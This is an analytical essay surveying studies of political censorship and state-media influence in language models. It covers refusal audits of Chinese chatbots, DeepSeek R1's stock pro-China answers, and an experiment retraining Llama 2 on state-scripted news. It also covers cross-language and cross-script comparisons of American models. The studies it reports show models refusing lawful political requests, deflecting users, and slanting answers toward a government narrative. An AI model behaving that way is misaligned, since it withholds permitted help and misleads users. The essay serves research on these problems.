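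APIs can have filters too. According to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Moonshot, which makes the chatbot Kimi, blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before its Kimi K3 model could answer. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), the older Kimi K2.6 returned 20 refusals through Moonshot's own API but none through an intermediary. Six of the 20 concerned Nintendo's annual report, which has no politically sensitive content.

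Some censorship is in a model's weights and so appears even in locally run copies, as with DeepSeek R1. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored but that three American models did not flag as harmful. R1 refused 2.7% of them outright. For the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, such as that Taiwan has always been Chinese territory. Because the researchers selected prompts that R1 censored, these figures show what form the censorship takes but not how common it is.

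In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1, through its API, to comment on 646 topics of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. It gave an error or a blank reply for only 12. For another 72, none of the words in the topic appeared in the final answer, although some had appeared in the model's reasoning. R1 refused much less often here than DeepSeek did in Pan and Xu's audit, which suggests that refusal rates depend heavily on the choice and wording of the questions.

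### Newer models

The newest models Pan and Xu tested date from early 2025, and some current Chinese models are more outspoken. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked GLM-5.3 Flash, a descendant of ChatGLM, whether China violates human rights. It answered yes and cited the United Nations. Other models are still selective about which political requests they fulfill. In *InfoOps Bench*, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless political requests but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China.

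The main problem with Pan and Xu's less-sensitive questions is that their topics differ from those of the other questions in fame as well as sensitivity. Liu, Yu and colleagues avoided this problem with a more controlled experiment in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026). They asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, and changed only the names of the cities and the word for the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of the same requests about a foreign country and 28.5% of those about an invented place. Kimi helped organise a petition in a Canadian city but not in a Chinese one. American models refused far less often overall, but they also refused more requests about China (23%) than about a foreign country (none).

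The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that would mobilise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the cause was pro-government (54% compared with 24%). The pattern resembles King, Pan and Roberts's finding that censors on social media were most concerned about collective action.

Liu and colleagues also raise a problem for Pan and Xu's comparison of languages. When they repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the answers deflected the request, for example by pointing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A count of refusals leaves out such answers, so it makes the models look more helpful in Chinese than they are. The difference in refusals between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was also smaller in Chinese, at 20 points compared with about 62 in English.

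Like Pan and Xu, Liu and colleagues do not claim that regulation caused what they found. When they compared Chinese and American models on a separate set of harmful requests, the Chinese models' extra tendency to refuse the political ones was not statistically significant, and the estimated difference disappeared without two of the American models.

Refusals may also be a poor guide to change over time. Guang Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that can read images and had two LLMs judge the answers. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the share of answers that advanced the government's narrative rose from 4.8% to 33.0%, while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. One answer described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade.

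These four models also differ in size, and one has a different architecture, so the trend may not reflect a change in how Alibaba handles politics. Human experts also often disagreed about which answers promoted the official narrative. But searching for refusal phrases, the method Pan and Xu used, found only 4.6% of the answers that the main LLM judge had flagged as promoting that narrative.

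## State-written news in the training data of American models

The American models in Pan and Xu's audit refused very few questions, and China's rules for chatbots do not apply to the companies that made these models. But, as Yang points out, most of the Chinese text available for training comes from an internet that the Chinese government controls. In a May 2026 *Nature* paper, Waight and colleagues tested whether this control gives the government influence over models it does not regulate.

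The researchers looked for "state-coordinated media", their term for news that the Chinese state scripts or curates. Newspapers print the scripted articles, which come from the Communist Party's Publicity Department. The curated articles appear in Xuexi Qiangguo, the Party's official study app.

Flooding may work better on a model than on people. Readers are likely to skip an article they have already seen, but a training program processes every copy the developer hasn't removed. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the paper's authors, describes how the same phrasing passes through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like ordinary web text. Newspaper readers can see who published an article, but a chatbot often gives no source, so the user can't tell that part of its answer began as a government script.

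### Finding the scripts

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open dataset of web pages that developers use to train LLMs. They broke each of its 189.5 million Chinese documents and each of the state-coordinated articles into five-word sequences. They counted a document as a match if its cosine similarity to any of those articles was at least 0.2. For two articles of equal length with no repeated sequences, a similarity of 0.2 means they share a fifth of their sequences, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

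About 3.1 million documents in CulturaX matched, or 1.64% of its Chinese text. The share was much higher among documents that named political leaders or institutions, and reached 24% among those with keywords about the plenums of the Party's Central Committee. A model trained on CulturaX would therefore learn about Chinese politics from texts with a much higher share of state-written news than the overall figure suggests.

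The companion page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* puts the 1.64% at about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison overstates the state's relative reach because Waight and colleagues counted state-coordinated text wherever somebody had copied it, but counted Wikipedia only on its own site. Developers also often add Wikipedia to their training data separately.

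Finding these articles in CulturaX doesn't prove that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on them. For their second study, Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text. They gave the first half of each phrase to GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, and checked whether the models could supply the rest. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general ones.

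The companion page *Memorization Evidence* gives a fairly generous rule: a completion counted as successful if changing fewer than about 40% of its characters would produce the original. Official language is also formulaic, so a model could complete some phrases without having been trained on the particular articles they came from, though it would still have had to learn the formulas somewhere. The test is good evidence that the models were trained on this kind of text, but it can't show how much of their training data consisted of it.

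### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

In the third study, an experiment, Waight and colleagues gave copies of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose weights are public, additional pretraining on different Chinese texts. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov 2026) reports that they picked this model because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media.

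Waight and colleagues trained one copy of a model on scripted news, another on unscripted news in state-controlled media, and a third on general Chinese web text from CulturaX. They asked each copy about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with those of a base model that had not received the extra text. They measured favourability by which of the two answers described the Chinese government more positively. If the extra training had no effect, the retrained copy would give the more positive answer about half the time.

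After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state news had a smaller effect, and general web text had an even smaller one. With 64,000 scripted articles, some answers changed completely. One changed from describing China as an autocracy to calling it democratic and using the Party's phrase "people's democracy".

The unscripted news makes the experiment informative. Scripted news differs from general web text not only in its author but also in its formality, its political subject matter and its origin in mainland newspapers. If Waight and colleagues had compared only those two, any of these differences might have explained the result. Unscripted state news shares most of these features and covers the same kinds of events, so the gap between its effect and that of scripted news is better evidence that the government's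 scripts themselves matter. Unscripted state news also had more effect than general web text, which suggests that control of the press matters even when officials don't supply the wording.

A score of 80% measures how often the retrained model's answer was more favourable, but not by how much. A slightly warmer description of Xi Jinping counts the same as a reversal on whether China is an autocracy. The experiment may also exaggerate the effect of state news in ordinary training. Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles in a concentrated batch at the end of its pretraining, whereas in a commercial model's training data they are scattered among billions of other documents. Commercial developers also do much more post-training, which could weaken the effect.

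The extra training on the Chinese scripts also changed the model's answers in other languages. The companion page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that these changes were largest in languages with similar writing systems, including Japanese and Chinese written in traditional characters. These languages share many characters with the scripts, so the model represents parts of their text in the same way.

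### The same questions in Chinese and English

Waight and colleagues could not retrain OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. But if those companies had trained on state-coordinated media, their models should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this with 828 prompts about six countries and their leaders and institutions, built from templates such as "Is [leader] a good leader?"

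Nine people compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each prompt had been in. When the prompts were about China, they rated the answer to the Chinese-language prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For prompts about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the difference was largely specific to China.

Waight and colleagues also used LLMs as judges, with GPT-4o judging the OpenAI models and Claude 3 Opus judging the Anthropic ones. The judges found the Chinese answer more favourable in 72.6% of the GPT-3.5 comparisons, close to the human figure. The share was 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. LLMs sometimes rate their own writing higher, but that is less of a problem here because both answers in each pair came from the same model.

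Researchers' questions may be more pointed than ordinary users' questions. For the fifth study, Waight and colleagues took 822 political questions in Chinese from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and translated them into English. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Chinese version produced the more favourable answer about 75% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and 68% for GPT-4o. The pattern therefore appears with real users' questions as well as the researchers' templates.

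The sixth study extends the comparison to 37 other countries. Waight and colleagues chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, because text in that language is likely to reflect one country's media. This excludes languages such as Spanish, whose text comes from many countries with different press laws. They gave four models 6,051 prompts and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

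Answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer was the more favourable one 75% of the time for countries in the index's worst category, compared with 54% for those in its best.

### Is Chinese text simply more favourable to China?

The writers' views could explain the difference between languages, as with the encyclopedias, because people may write more warmly about their own country than foreigners do. The fourth study's near-even result for other countries does not rule this out, because it shows only that Chinese text isn't more favorable about everything.

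The sixth study is a better test of whether national pride is enough to explain the results. For most countries with a free press, answers in the country's language and in English differed little in how favourable they were to that country, whereas national pride should have made the local-language answers more favourable. The Llama 2 experiment also counts against this explanation, since scripted news had more effect than other Chinese text.

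Neither result entirely rules out popular opinion as an explanation. General Chinese web text also made Llama 2 more favourable to China, so part of the effect does not depend on state-scripted news. But this text does not show what Chinese speakers would write without state control, because some of it matches state-coordinated media and censorship affects much of the rest. The experiment therefore can't separate popular opinion from the broader effects of censorship.

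Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-national result is correlational. Countries with little press freedom also differ from freer ones in wealth, culture and the amount of text they put online, any of which might affect a model's answers. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the gap between Chinese and English answers in the commercial models comes from state media. English is not a neutral baseline either, and a gap could arise because English-language sources are harsher about China. A more favourable answer is not always less accurate.

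The researchers also found no sign that governments had set out to influence these models, and they think the effect is probably a by-product of how developers collect text. They worry that governments may now try to influence models deliberately. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that the researchers consider it unclear whether future models will be more or less sensitive to state media.

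### Simplified and Traditional Chinese

Comparing Simplified with Traditional Chinese avoids some of the problems of comparing Chinese with English. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, whereas Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones. The same sentence can be written in either script, but computers store many of the characters differently, so a model may associate the two versions with different text.

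*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) used this difference to test seven American models. The prompts covered 582 keywords that Chinese platforms censor, 500 political prisoners, 65 other sensitive subjects and, for comparison, 491 random nouns with no political meaning. If general cultural differences alone explained the gap between the scripts, the nouns should produce a similar gap.

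Some of ChatGPT's answers were very different in Simplified and Traditional characters. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, it described farming, festivals and "some tense relations" with Han people, whereas in Traditional characters it described surveillance, detention camps and genocide.

The overall results are less clear because the measures often disagreed, although every model showed a significant difference on at least one. Four of the seven models gave more neutral answers in Simplified characters, as expected if censorship had removed opinions from the training text. Ahmed and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish Baidu Baike from Chinese Wikipedia, the same contrast Yang and Roberts had used. For four models, it flagged more of the Simplified answers than of the Traditional ones as resembling censored text. For the two Claude models, it flagged almost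 none of the Simplified answers but a substantial share of the Traditional ones.

Refusals do not fit the theory well either. The seven models together gave 9,835 refusals in Traditional characters and 7,850 in Simplified. Ahmed and colleagues count a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of bias, which makes this measure hard to interpret. For some models, even the random nouns produced significant differences on some measures.

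Ahmed and colleagues call their evidence "conclusive", but it supports only the weaker claim that some American models treat sensitive Chinese subjects differently depending on the script. The comparison could also miss part of the effect, because state news influences answers in Traditional characters too. In the Llama 2 experiment, state news in one script also made answers in the other more favourable.

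### Newer models and DeepSeek V4 Pro

In 2026 Waight and colleagues repeated the *Nature* paper's comparison of Chinese and English on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and two from DeepSeek. According to the companion page *Model Audit*, all nine still described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese.

This time they dropped every question that a model had refused in either language. In the original study, they had sent refusals to the judges, and a refusal usually lost. A model that refused more often in English could therefore have seemed more favourable to China in Chinese. Refusals probably made little difference for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which refused almost nothing in Pan and Xu's audit, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the newer audit's prompts in at least one language.

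DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model made in China, gave answers about China that were strongly favourable even in English. It described the country's political system as "whole-process people's democracy" and its legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". Its Chinese answers were more favourable than its English ones only 59% of the time, so comparing the two languages alone could make the model seem to have little bias.

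Waight and colleagues therefore also compared the models with one another in the same language. They combined the results in a Bradley-Terry model, which works much like a chess rating. Each competitor has a strength *s*, and the probability that competitor A beats competitor B is

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

One model "beats" another when it gives a more favourable answer about China. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first in both Chinese and English, with a strength about 40 times the average, so it would beat an average competitor in about 40 of every 41 comparisons.

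This ranking relies on only two LLM judges, one of them an older DeepSeek model. *Cross-Model Audit* reports that each model faced only two others directly, so the rating method had to infer the remaining comparisons. The result also can't show whether V4 Pro's favourability comes from pretraining or post-training.

The newer models also completed more of the distinctive state-media phrases than the older ones, but part of that increase may come from a change in method. Waight and colleagues let the newer models write up to 256 tokens instead of 64 and accepted a match anywhere in the continuation rather than only at the start, which gave the newer models more chances to produce a match.

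*Cross-National Audit* found that the cross-national pattern held too, although V4 Pro refused a third of the prompts and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%. Refusals can also follow a country's speech laws. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, eight of them American, with English requests for flyers and poems criticising the authorities. The models refused 34% of requests about five places that punish such criticism and 14% about five that do not. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% and 1% respectively, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none. The Board could not determine the cause.
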